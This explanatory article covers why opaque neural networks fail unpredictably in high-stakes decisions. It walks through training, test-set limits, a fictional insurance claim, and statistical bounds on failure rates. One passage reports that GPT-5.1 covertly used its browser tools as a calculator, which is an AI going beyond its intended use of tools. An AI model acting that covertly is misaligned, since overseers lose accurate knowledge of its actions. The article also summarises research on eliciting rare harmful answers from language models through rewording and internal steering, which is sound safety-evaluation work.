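# Unpredictable failures of opaque neural networks in high-stakes decisions

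## What opaque networks are and what makes a failure unpredictable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Hospitals use these networks to transcribe medical visits, public bodies to translate official messages, car companies to drive vehicles, and insurers to help decide which claims to pay. Many of these networks are accurate most of the time. They are also opaque, meaning that nobody outside the company that built them, and often nobody inside it, can trace an output to reasons a person could check.

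Ordinary testing gives a fair estimate of how often an opaque network goes wrong on average, but it may give almost no indication of which cases the network will get wrong, in what way, and with what consequences. People who rely on such a network can easily confuse knowing its average error rate with being able to predict its errors.

### Training and testing

A network that estimates repair costs from photographs of damaged cars receives each photograph as a long list of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. The numbers pass through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own set of weights, adds up the results and sends a new number to the next layer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and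 basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. Engineers choose the number of layers and neurons, but not the weights.

Training sets the weights. *From bias to black boxes* (du Preez, Bennet and colleagues, 2024), a paper for actuaries, explains that the model typically starts out random, and an algorithm then tries to reduce the difference between its output and a target. Suppose the first photograph shows a dented door that cost $1,500 to repair, and the untrained network outputs $4,000. For every weight, the algorithm works out whether a slight increase would widen or narrow the $2,500 gap, and moves the weight a little in the direction that narrows it. In symbols, each weight w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where L measures the size of the errors, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which L changes as w changes, and η is a small step size. After many passes through many thousands of photographs,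 the outputs come close to the garage bills.

This procedure never produces an explicit rule. No single weight means "a dented door costs $1,500". What the network has learned about doors is spread across many weights, which also contribute to estimates about bumpers and headlights. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that older "expert systems", by contrast, exposed their reasoning as explicit rules, so an auditor could find the line about doors and dispute it.

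Without such lines, a model can come to depend on patterns that nobody chose. Du Preez's group trained a model on synthetic motor-insurance data to see whether ordinary details such as marital status, credit score and braking habits would reveal a driver's sex. On data it had not seen, the model correctly identified the woman in a random man-and-woman pair about 92% of the time, so deleting the column marked "sex" does not remove that information from the data. The model was a collection of decision trees, not a neural network, but they expect the problem to be larger in networks, which may have hundreds of inputs and millions of weights.

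Engineers use a held-out test to check whether training has worked. Before training, they set aside some of the examples, say 2,000 photographs out of 20,000. Afterwards they run the trained network on those photographs and compare its estimates with the real bills. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would do badly on this test. As the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* puts it, "Anything goes on the training set"; models are ranked by their test-set results alone.

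The score estimates how the network will do on further cases from the same source. If all the photographs came from one sunny city, the score does not estimate how the network will do on pictures of cars under snow. Engineers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. Reusing one test set causes a subtler problem. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the general danger with a cartoon about jelly beans, in which testing enough colours for a link with acne eventually produces one that passes the usual statistical threshold by luck. A team that scores hundreds of candidate networks on the same 2,000 photographs and keeps the best runs a similar risk. Even without such reuse, many different networks can tie for the best score, which is called underspecification.

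### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a function a "black box" if it is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Deep networks, which have many layers, tend to be black boxes because of their complexity. Her main example of a proprietary black box is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, though they could see the omission at once if they had the formula.

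Disclosure, which a court or regulator can order, would therefore end secrecy but do much less about complexity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers who have all the weights of a large model still often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The techniques they use to study the model's inner workings require major simplifying assumptions. An insurer that buys a network from a software company usually has both problems. It cannot make sense of the weights, and it may also lack information it could understand, such as a description of the training data or the seller's list of known faults.

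### One claim, step by step

In a fictional example, Marta Silva's car is hit from behind. She sends her insurer photographs of the damage and a recording of her doctor dictating notes in Portuguese. One neural network uses the photographs to estimate the repair cost at $1,500, which is about right. A second transcribes the recording. The doctor says *sem dor cervical prévia* ("without previous neck pain"), but the network writes *com* ("with") instead of *sem*. A third network accurately translates the incorrect transcript as "with previous neck pain".

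A fourth network reads the whole file and produces a risk score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the insurer probably should not pay. The score would have been 0.25 if the notes had been right, but it is 0.70 because the neck complaint seems to predate the accident. The insurer refuses the injury part of any claim that scores above 0.60, subject to a check by a claims handler. The handler reads about the earlier neck pain in the English summary and agrees with the refusal. The insurer pays Silva $1,500 for the door and nothing for the injury.

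This is a silent failure, a wrong output that looks normal and sets off no error or alarm. The Portuguese sentence is grammatical, the English is fluent, the score is in its usual range, and the refusal matches the file. Only the recording would reveal the mistake, and nobody has a reason to play it. Pan's group describes a chain of events that is even harder to diagnose. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The action is wrong even though no component appears to have failed.

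Silva's claim could have gone wrong at other points. Rain on the door might have looked like old rust in the photographs. The speech network might have filled a long pause with a sentence the doctor never spoke. Fluent output with no basis in the audio or source text is called hallucination. The risk network might have given weight to her postcode. The handler might not have caught such errors, because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists call this automation bias, and a tidy summary does little to counter it.

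### Which inputs, what form, how much harm

Long before neural networks came into wide use, engineers had to think about failures they could not list. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which draws on the debate about nuclear reactors, reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the entire set of triplets (s, p, x). Kaplan and Garrick reject the common shortcut of multiplying probability by damage because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance.

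For a network, the scenario column has to cover both the kind of input that causes trouble and the kind of mistake that follows, so unpredictability has three parts. A failure is unpredictable if, before it happened, nobody could state which inputs would trigger it, what form it would take, or how much harm it would do, even if the average error rate was well known. Silva's insurer might have known that its speech network struggled with poor recordings (the trigger) without knowing whether the result would be a misspelt drug name or a reversed diagnosis (the form). It might have known both and still not known whether the typical harm was a $50 loss or an operation. Engineers use the term "failure mode" for a way of going wrong that recurs with some kind of input or situation, and they can plan for the ones they know about.

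Kaplan and Garrick also answer the objection that the table may omit scenarios. They add a last row, "other", for everything nobody has thought of, and give it a probability too. The table for a network with a measured error rate of 2% and no known failure modes would have only that last row, with the probability filled in but the scenario and damage blank.

They add that risk depends on what the person judging it knows, and give the example of a Los Angeles man who would have said it was perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox because he didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, a software company may know of a fault that its customers cannot foresee. Opacity through secrecy produces many failures of this sort, which are unpredictable only to the people who suffer them.

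### Two systems with the same error rate

Suppose two systems each decide 10,000 claims a year and wrongly refuse 200, an error rate of 2%. System A's errors are random. System B makes all its errors on the 400 customers whose medical notes are in Portuguese, and gets half of those claims wrong.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among 10,000 claims | 200 | 200 |
| Among the 400 claims with Portuguese notes | about 8 | 200 |
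| Among the other 9,600 | about 192 | 0 |
| Expected errors in a random test of 500 claims | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong refusals if Portuguese claims rise to 2,000 of 10,000 | about 200 | about 1,000 |

A test score does not show whether a network's failures are predictable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) criticizes evaluations of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for the same reason. Two agents can have equal accuracy even though one always fails the same few tasks and the other fails at random.

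Which system is worse depends on what the insurer knows. Nobody can predict which of System A's customers will suffer next, but the insurer can set money aside because the yearly total is steady at 200, give or take about 15. System B's failures are easier to prevent once somebody sorts the errors by language, because a bilingual clerk could then handle those 400 files. Until then, the insurer may enter a market with many Portuguese speakers and see its error rate rise from 2% to 10%. Sorting also works only if the files record the relevant detail. If the errors had come from one clinic's cheap microphone, the ten errors in the test might have looked like bad luck.

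### Human mistakes and ordinary bugs

People and conventional software also make mistakes on claims. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI errors stand out for their weirdness, not their frequency or severity. Human mistakes cluster at the edges of what a person knows, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. To Schneier and Sanders, large language models, the networks behind chatbots, seem to make mistakes at random and with full confidence. They also acknowledge some similarities, such as that a small change of wording can swing a model's answer just as it can swing people's answers to an opinion poll.

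Their essay relies on experience and offers no measurements, and its claim is too broad to apply to all networks. System B's errors cluster tightly, but in a pattern that an experienced claims manager wouldn't think to check. The point about confidence is also dated. Rabanser's team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, had improved noticeably. But even a perfectly calibrated model may give no hint about which answers to distrust, for example if it is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence. The team also found that models had generally improved at reporting higher confidence for successes than for failures in a customer-service test, but found no clear improvement in a test of general assistance.

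Many insurance errors have nothing to do with neural networks. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of denials that 15 large private insurers issued to Medicare patients and their providers in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 18% of the payment denials were for requests that met the rules. Most of those in the sample resulted from human or system errors. One reviewer overlooked an authorisation already on file and refused to pay $336 for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. In another case, a misprogrammed system selected the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider, treated the provider as out of network, and denied a $108 payment. The insurer noticed the fault only after the inspector general asked for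 data, and then reported that it might have affected 163 other requests.

Silent failures, and faults that repeat until somebody notices, both predate neural networks. HHS OIG noted that reviewers err case by case, while a faulty system keeps generating wrong denials. A network can also repeat its errors, because every claim runs through the same weights and one flaw can produce many errors together, which is called correlated failure. But a network is harder to repair. In the taxpayer-number case, the insurer could identify the faulty step, count the requests it might have affected and start fixing it. If a network misreads *sem*, there is no faulty line of code to find. Engineers can retrain it on more Portuguese recordings, but they then have to test again for whatever else the new weights have changed.

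A second run does not always settle what happened, either. Rabanser's team gave each agent the same task five times, with the setting that controls deliberate randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models. A human reviewer may also decide the same file differently on different days, but a colleague can ask why and sometimes get a useful answer.

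### What the evidence can show

Different kinds of evidence cover different parts of this problem. Mathematical arguments apply to every system that satisfies their assumptions, but they can't show whether a particular product does. Laboratory researchers can establish a cause by changing one thing at a time, but this doesn't show how often that cause operates in a working insurance office. Auditors of speech and translation systems compare outputs with a known correct answer, but only for the speakers and sentences they chose. Crash records and defect investigations document real harm, but calculating a rate also requires a count of the miles driven. For this reason, Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify causes but not to compute rates. Court and appeals files have a related problem, known as selective labels, because they show the outcome only for people who contested a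 decision, and Silva may never do so. Studies of monitoring software and human reviewers measure how many errors a check catches among those the researchers already knew about, so they provide limited evidence about errors nobody has thought of. Insurers' prices and exclusions reflect the judgement of people with money at stake, but a high price may mean either that they expect large losses or that they don't know what to expect.

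## Mathematical limits on what testing can show

Suppose Silva's insurer tests its risk network on 3,000 past claims, and experts who study every file find no mistakes. A network that fails on one claim in 10,000 would still have about a 74% chance of passing this test without an error. Statisticians can calculate an upper limit on the error rate after a clean test, but the limit is higher than many people expect, and the calculation depends on conditions that systems in use often don't meet.

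### The rule of three

If a network fails on each claim with probability p, it gets one claim right with probability 1 − p and n separate claims right with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

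The experts found no mistakes in 3,000 claims, so the bound is 3/3,000, or one failure in 1,000. An insurer that decides a million claims a year therefore has to allow for up to about 1,000 wrong decisions a year from a network that made none in testing. The real number may be much lower, but the test can't show that. If the experts had found one mistake, the bound would have risen to about 4.7/3,000, or nearly 1,600 wrong decisions a year.

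The bound is inversely proportional to the size of the test, so to lower it from 1,000 failures to 10, the insurer must test 300,000 claims without finding a failure. A computer can process that many quickly, but failures can be silent, so somebody has to work out the right answer to each claim. At half an hour per claim, that takes 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person.

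Testing can meet more modest targets. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a method in which experts check a system's answers to pilot tasks, and the organisation uses the results to choose a rule for releasing later answers without review. The method aims to guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that no more than a fraction α of the released answers are wrong. An insurer that set α at 2% and δ at 5% could reasonably expect at most 20 errors per 1,000 released answers, but it would not know which answers were wrong.

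### The reliability arguments of 1993

Engineers faced the same problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If the software receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), or about 1 − e^(−Kpt). The target implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel.

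Fixing bugs during testing brings diminishing returns, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and testers seldom trigger the ones that remain. In one program that other researchers had debugged, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six stages of repair. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft target, and that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

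Testers also cannot save time by making the test harsher. A bridge that holds 60 tonnes will hold 40, so one severe test can replace many mild ones. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Similarly, a speech recognition network that correctly transcribes a very noisy recording may still get a clear one wrong.

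Another idea is to have three separately written programs vote on each answer. If each fails once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle correctly. An insurer that buys a second network to check its first can't assume it will catch the first one's errors, especially if both learned from similar recordings. To measure how often they fail together, the insurer would need the long test it had hoped to avoid.

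These arguments have an exception that matters for insurance. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day, and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they can verify even the one-in-a-billion target in 1.32 years. Claims networks also receive inputs slowly, but testers take a long time to check each one.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what a person may reasonably believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. For somebody with no earlier opinion, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

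t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A thousand hours without failure therefore justifies a 50% chance that the next thousand will also be free of failure, but only a one-in-a-million chance for the next billion. Justifying a 50% chance for the next billion hours requires first observing a billion hours without failure.

### How many miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, its operator would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

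That figure assumes perfect performance. Once deaths occur, the operator has to estimate a rate, which takes far more driving.

| What the operator wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
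| The rate is 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

The gap between the columns is encouraging for common harms, because a large fleet can collect 161 million miles. For deaths, proof takes longer as the cars improve. The benchmark also changes over time, and the death rate with human drivers was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. If a fleet needs decades to show that it matches the 2013 rate, that rate may be outdated by the time it finishes.

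### What the calculations assume

In an exchange that Derek Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defends the RAND conclusion but notes that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". The rule of three assumes both this invariance and independent trials.

Test cases are not independent when the same cause can make many of them fail. Suppose the 3,000 test claims came from 30 clinics, 100 from each, and that one type of microphone makes the network fail on every claim from clinics that use it. A test with no failures then amounts to 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of clinics with that microphone is about 10%, not 0.1%.

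The software also has to stay the same. Retraining gives a network new weights, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials goes back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and see no way to regain confidence except by running the repaired version for a long time. This makes the record of Waymo, a robotaxi company, harder to interpret, because its mileage spans many software versions, including one that changed how its cars behaved.

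Unchanged conditions are the hardest assumption to protect, because the insurer doesn't control what its customers send. System B's error rate rose with its share of Portuguese claims, and the same can happen to a network that made no mistakes in testing. Suppose rare cases make up a share w of all claims, and the network gets a fraction r of them wrong. If it gets a fraction c of the common cases wrong, its overall error rate is

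E = w × r + (1 − w) × c

Suppose the rare cases are accidents on electric scooters, which make up 0.1% of claims, and the network gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Then E is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0, or 0.1%. A test of 3,000 claims would contain about three scooter accidents on average, but about 5% of the time it would contain none, and the network would make no errors. An error rate of 0.1% is therefore about the highest that an error-free test of this size fails to rule out at 95% confidence. If the insurer then signs a contract with a scooter rental company and scooter accidents rise to 5% of claims, the error rate also rises to 5%, and the network gets 50,000 claims in a million wrong instead of 1,000.

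If the insurer knew that no group would grow more than k-fold, it could replace the bound 3/n with 3k/n. If no group more than doubles, the bound only doubles, to 6/n. But no value of k works for a kind of claim that did not exist when the insurer ran the test. An out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike those in the training data, may catch some of these claims, but such detectors also miss some unfamiliar inputs.

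### Testing rare cases on purpose

Engineers can use stratified sampling to test rare cases without waiting for them to turn up. They divide the cases into groups and test each group separately. If the insurer collects 300 scooter claims and the network gets them all right, the bound on the error rate for that group is 1%. Even when scooters make up 5% of claims, they can then add only about 500 errors per million claims, rather than the 50,000 that would occur if the network got every scooter claim wrong.

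However, somebody must first think of testing scooter claims. The insurer could try every combination of ten yes-or-no details, such as whether the notes are handwritten or the accident happened at night. That makes 1,024 groups, and testing each with 3,000 claims would take about three million claims. Even then, the detail that causes the failures might not be among the ten.

Importance sampling also fills the test with dangerous cases, but then corrects for the distortion. Suppose half of a 3,000-claim test consists of scooter accidents, which make up only 0.1% of real claims. Each scooter error then counts for 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of an error. If the network gets 150 of the 1,500 scooter claims wrong, those errors add 150 × 0.002 / 3,000 to the estimated error rate, or one failure in 10,000 claims. An ordinary test of the same size would contain about three scooter accidents, and the network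 would probably get all of them right. The correction works only if the insurer knows how common scooter accidents are among real claims.

Car makers can also create dangerous cases in a simulator. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic simulator that makes hazards more frequent and estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A 1,000-fold speed-up would cut 11 billion miles to 11 million simulated ones. Each inserted hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a rear-end hazard might start when a simulated car comes within 20 metres of another moving at least 5 metres a second slower. Such a simulator can reveal a car's surprising reaction to a hazard the designers included, but it gives no information about hazards missing from both their list and the driving data behind the simulated traffic.

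Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the simulated environment and the program that marks the answers are correct. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit for all software, and that how much anyone can claim depends on the system and the available evidence.

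Users' past conversations give the makers of language models an unusually good source of realistic test cases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method in which a new model writes the next reply to the opening of an old conversation, and that reply is checked for misbehaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed its predictions before looking at any data from real use. According to AlgeriaTech, OpenAI's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and in the worst cases by about 10.

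The method also found that GPT-5.1 was covertly using its browser tools as a calculator, a failure that nobody had listed. This is good evidence that realistic testing can find unknown failures as well as count known ones. But the method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour just below that threshold could occur almost 5,000 times daily. OpenAI's technical paper, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, divides the remaining difficulty into generating enough replies, the only part that more computing power solves, and auditing them sensitively enough to notice what is wrong.

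### Prior evidence and formal proof

People rarely judge a system on its test results alone. They may also know that the same team has built ten good systems before. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for somebody who starts with no opinion about the team's methods, the expected probability of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten out of ten gives 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next system will miss its target. This also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Strong earlier beliefs can support strong conclusions, but the conclusions then rest mostly on those beliefs. In their example, a person who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it has even odds of running a million hours without failure only if they practically believed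 this before testing.

A mathematical proof can cover every input of a certain kind, which no sample can do. For the insurer's photograph network f, a useful property to prove might be that small changes in brightness never move the repair estimate by more than $100. Formally, for a photograph x, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 100 for every x′ whose pixels are all within ε of those in x.

One way to prove it is to follow ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 1.0 and 1.1 and b between 0.5 and 0.6. Its output lies between 2 × 1.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and 2 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 1.7. A program repeats this for every neuron, layer by layer, to get a range for the final estimate. If that range is narrow enough, the property holds for all the altered photographs. If it is too wide, the result is inconclusive, because the errors in these ranges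 build up from layer to layer. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind, and the makers of large networks usually have other priorities.

The bigger limitation is that somebody has to state the property as a formula. This can be done for "brightness doesn't matter much", but not for "the transcript matches what the doctor said", because no formula picks out the recordings in which a doctor says *sem*. If there were one, the insurer could use it instead of the network. Littlewood and Strigini make the related point that all proofs of software apply to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. The photograph network could still mistake rain for rust even if its estimate stayed steady under every change of brightness.

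### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, by studying how the largest floods grow as the record gets longer. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produces a safe answer today may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a dangerous one. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability.

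Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law, C × n^(−k), where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. A developer who ran each of those 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the exponent of ten has halved, and if the power law holds, it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 will then have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 100,000 will produce the dangerous answer one time in ten.

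The team tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. The team's forecasts are valuable because they could warn of failures that had not yet appeared, but a factor of ten is still a wide margin for anyone deciding how much money to set aside.

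To make these forecasts, the developer must name the behaviour in advance and have a way to recognise it. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because a computer can calculate that directly. The test queries must also come from the same source as the queries in deployment, and the team did not study what happens when they don't. The deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas real services may handle billions of queries.

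Later work relaxes some of these requirements. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer, not just a fixed sentence. They alter a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more likely, collect those answers, and use importance sampling to calculate how likely the original model is to give a harmful answer. The estimates match those from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method requires access to the weights and a second model to judge the answers. Their experiment with 313 harmful requests shows why such estimates are needed. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them.

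Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording can greatly raise the risk of a harmful answer. The model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering one question about spreading xenophobia harmfully, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence about the risk from similar queries. Estimates for many queries were more useful. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers closely predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. However, both parts came from the same set, so the test involved no distribution shift.

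*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model produces extreme replies. It needs only prompts and replies, so it can be used on models whose weights are secret. A program generates random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme replies, creates variations on them, and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour that only one random prompt in 1,000 would produce. The researchers estimated how often models produce extremely long replies with as few as 200 trials. But these probabilities apply to artificial prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use.

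*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure is different from knowing its probability. All these forecasting methods can estimate the probability of a behaviour that nobody has yet observed, but only after somebody has described it. A hospital could use them to estimate how often its speech network will reverse a negative such as *sem*, but not how often it will make a kind of error that nobody has imagined.

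### Bounded rates, unlisted failures

These limits also apply to conventional software, which was the subject of the 1993 arguments. But engineers can read conventional code and look for faults that testing would miss. With an opaque network, people have to rely more on tests, so the limits of testing matter more.

The results show that even the rate of very rare failures can't be predicted from any practical amount of failure-free testing. For more common failures, an insurer can bound the rate as long as future claims resemble the test. Testing may reveal some of the failures' triggers and forms, as OpenAI's did, but a clean test never proves that the list is complete. The rule of three caps the probability of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row without describing anything in it. The 1,000 failures that Silva's insurer has to allow for could be 1,000 underpaid claims for car doors or 1,000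 refused operations.

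## Laboratory experiments on networks with equal scores and different failures

Suppose the company that makes the insurer's photograph network trains two copies with the same program and the same photographs. It changes only the random seed, the number from which a computer generates random choices such as the starting weights. Both copies do equally well on the held-out test, so the company sells the one that finished first. Experiments since 2020 show that two such copies can fail on different photographs and respond differently to a distribution shift, and that these differences may not show up in their test scores.

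D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, blame underspecification, the existence of many models with tied scores. Their simplest example involves no neural network. An epidemiologist wants to forecast an epidemic from its first weeks, but doesn't know β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, or D, the number of days a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, grows according to

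dI/dt = (β − 1/D) × I

The early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. In an invented example, this difference is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second less than 5%. In the team's simulation, which version the program produced depended on its initial guess for D.

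### Fifty copies of one image network

D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the seed. On the held-out test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The team then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Engineers would have to test each copy rather than measure the drop once and allow for it, because a copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

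Two copies with equal average scores also typically gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. A complete list of one copy's mistakes would therefore be a poor guide to another's, which matters to any company that retrains its network regularly.

The team found similar problems in networks designed for medical use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On 287 photographs from a fifth type, the copies' scores varied more than on the standard test, and the team calculated that a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Two copies had almost identical calibration on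 each familiar camera type but clearly different calibration on the new one. If a clinic replaced its camera, the diagnoses its network made with 80% confidence could be correct more or less often than before, and the size of the change would depend on which copy the clinic had bought.

The same experiment on a network for skin conditions was less conclusive. For patients with one skin type, accuracy varied between copies more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). But the team checked four skin types and found no clear effect in the other three, so this is weak evidence.

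A third medical experiment used the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and all had similar scores. Hospitals do most routine blood tests in the morning and often order extra ones at other hours for patients who need closer monitoring, so the time of a test is a clue to how worried the doctors are. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant, the networks' scores fell and varied more. Two networks that differed only in their seed each reversed many decisions after these changes, mostly in different cases. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test, so this clue was not necessary for the original scores.

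### Why a larger test of the same kind does not help

A held-out test checks a network's answers but not the patterns that produced them. Suppose that in the insurer's photographs, all the cars needing serious repairs are outside one garage with blue doors. One copy of the network relies on bent metal and the other on blue doors. Because the two clues always agree, the copies give the same estimates for every held-out photograph, whether there are 2,000 or two million. The rule of three would give both the same bound. Their estimates differ only when a wrecked car is photographed outside another garage.

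Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, built images from four tiles, which showed a handwritten digit, a photographed house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the training images, all four tiles indicated the same answer. A network trained in the ordinary way used only a few pixels of the handwritten digit. It was right about 99% of the time when the digit still indicated the answer, and about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when only one of the other tiles did.

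The researchers then trained several networks together and penalised them for relying on the same features. For each image, the program calculates every network's gradient, a list of how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If v and w are the gradients of two networks, the penalty is

cos²(v, w) = (v · w)² / ((v · v)(w · w))

This equals 1 if the networks respond to the same pixels in the same proportions, and 0 if the gradients are at right angles. A second penalty discouraged the networks from relying on isolated pixels, which rarely vary on their own in real images. After further training, a set of eight networks included one that was 91% accurate on house numbers, one that was 81% accurate on clothing and one that was 67% accurate on vehicles. Networks trained in the ordinary way had not used these clues, although the training images contained them.

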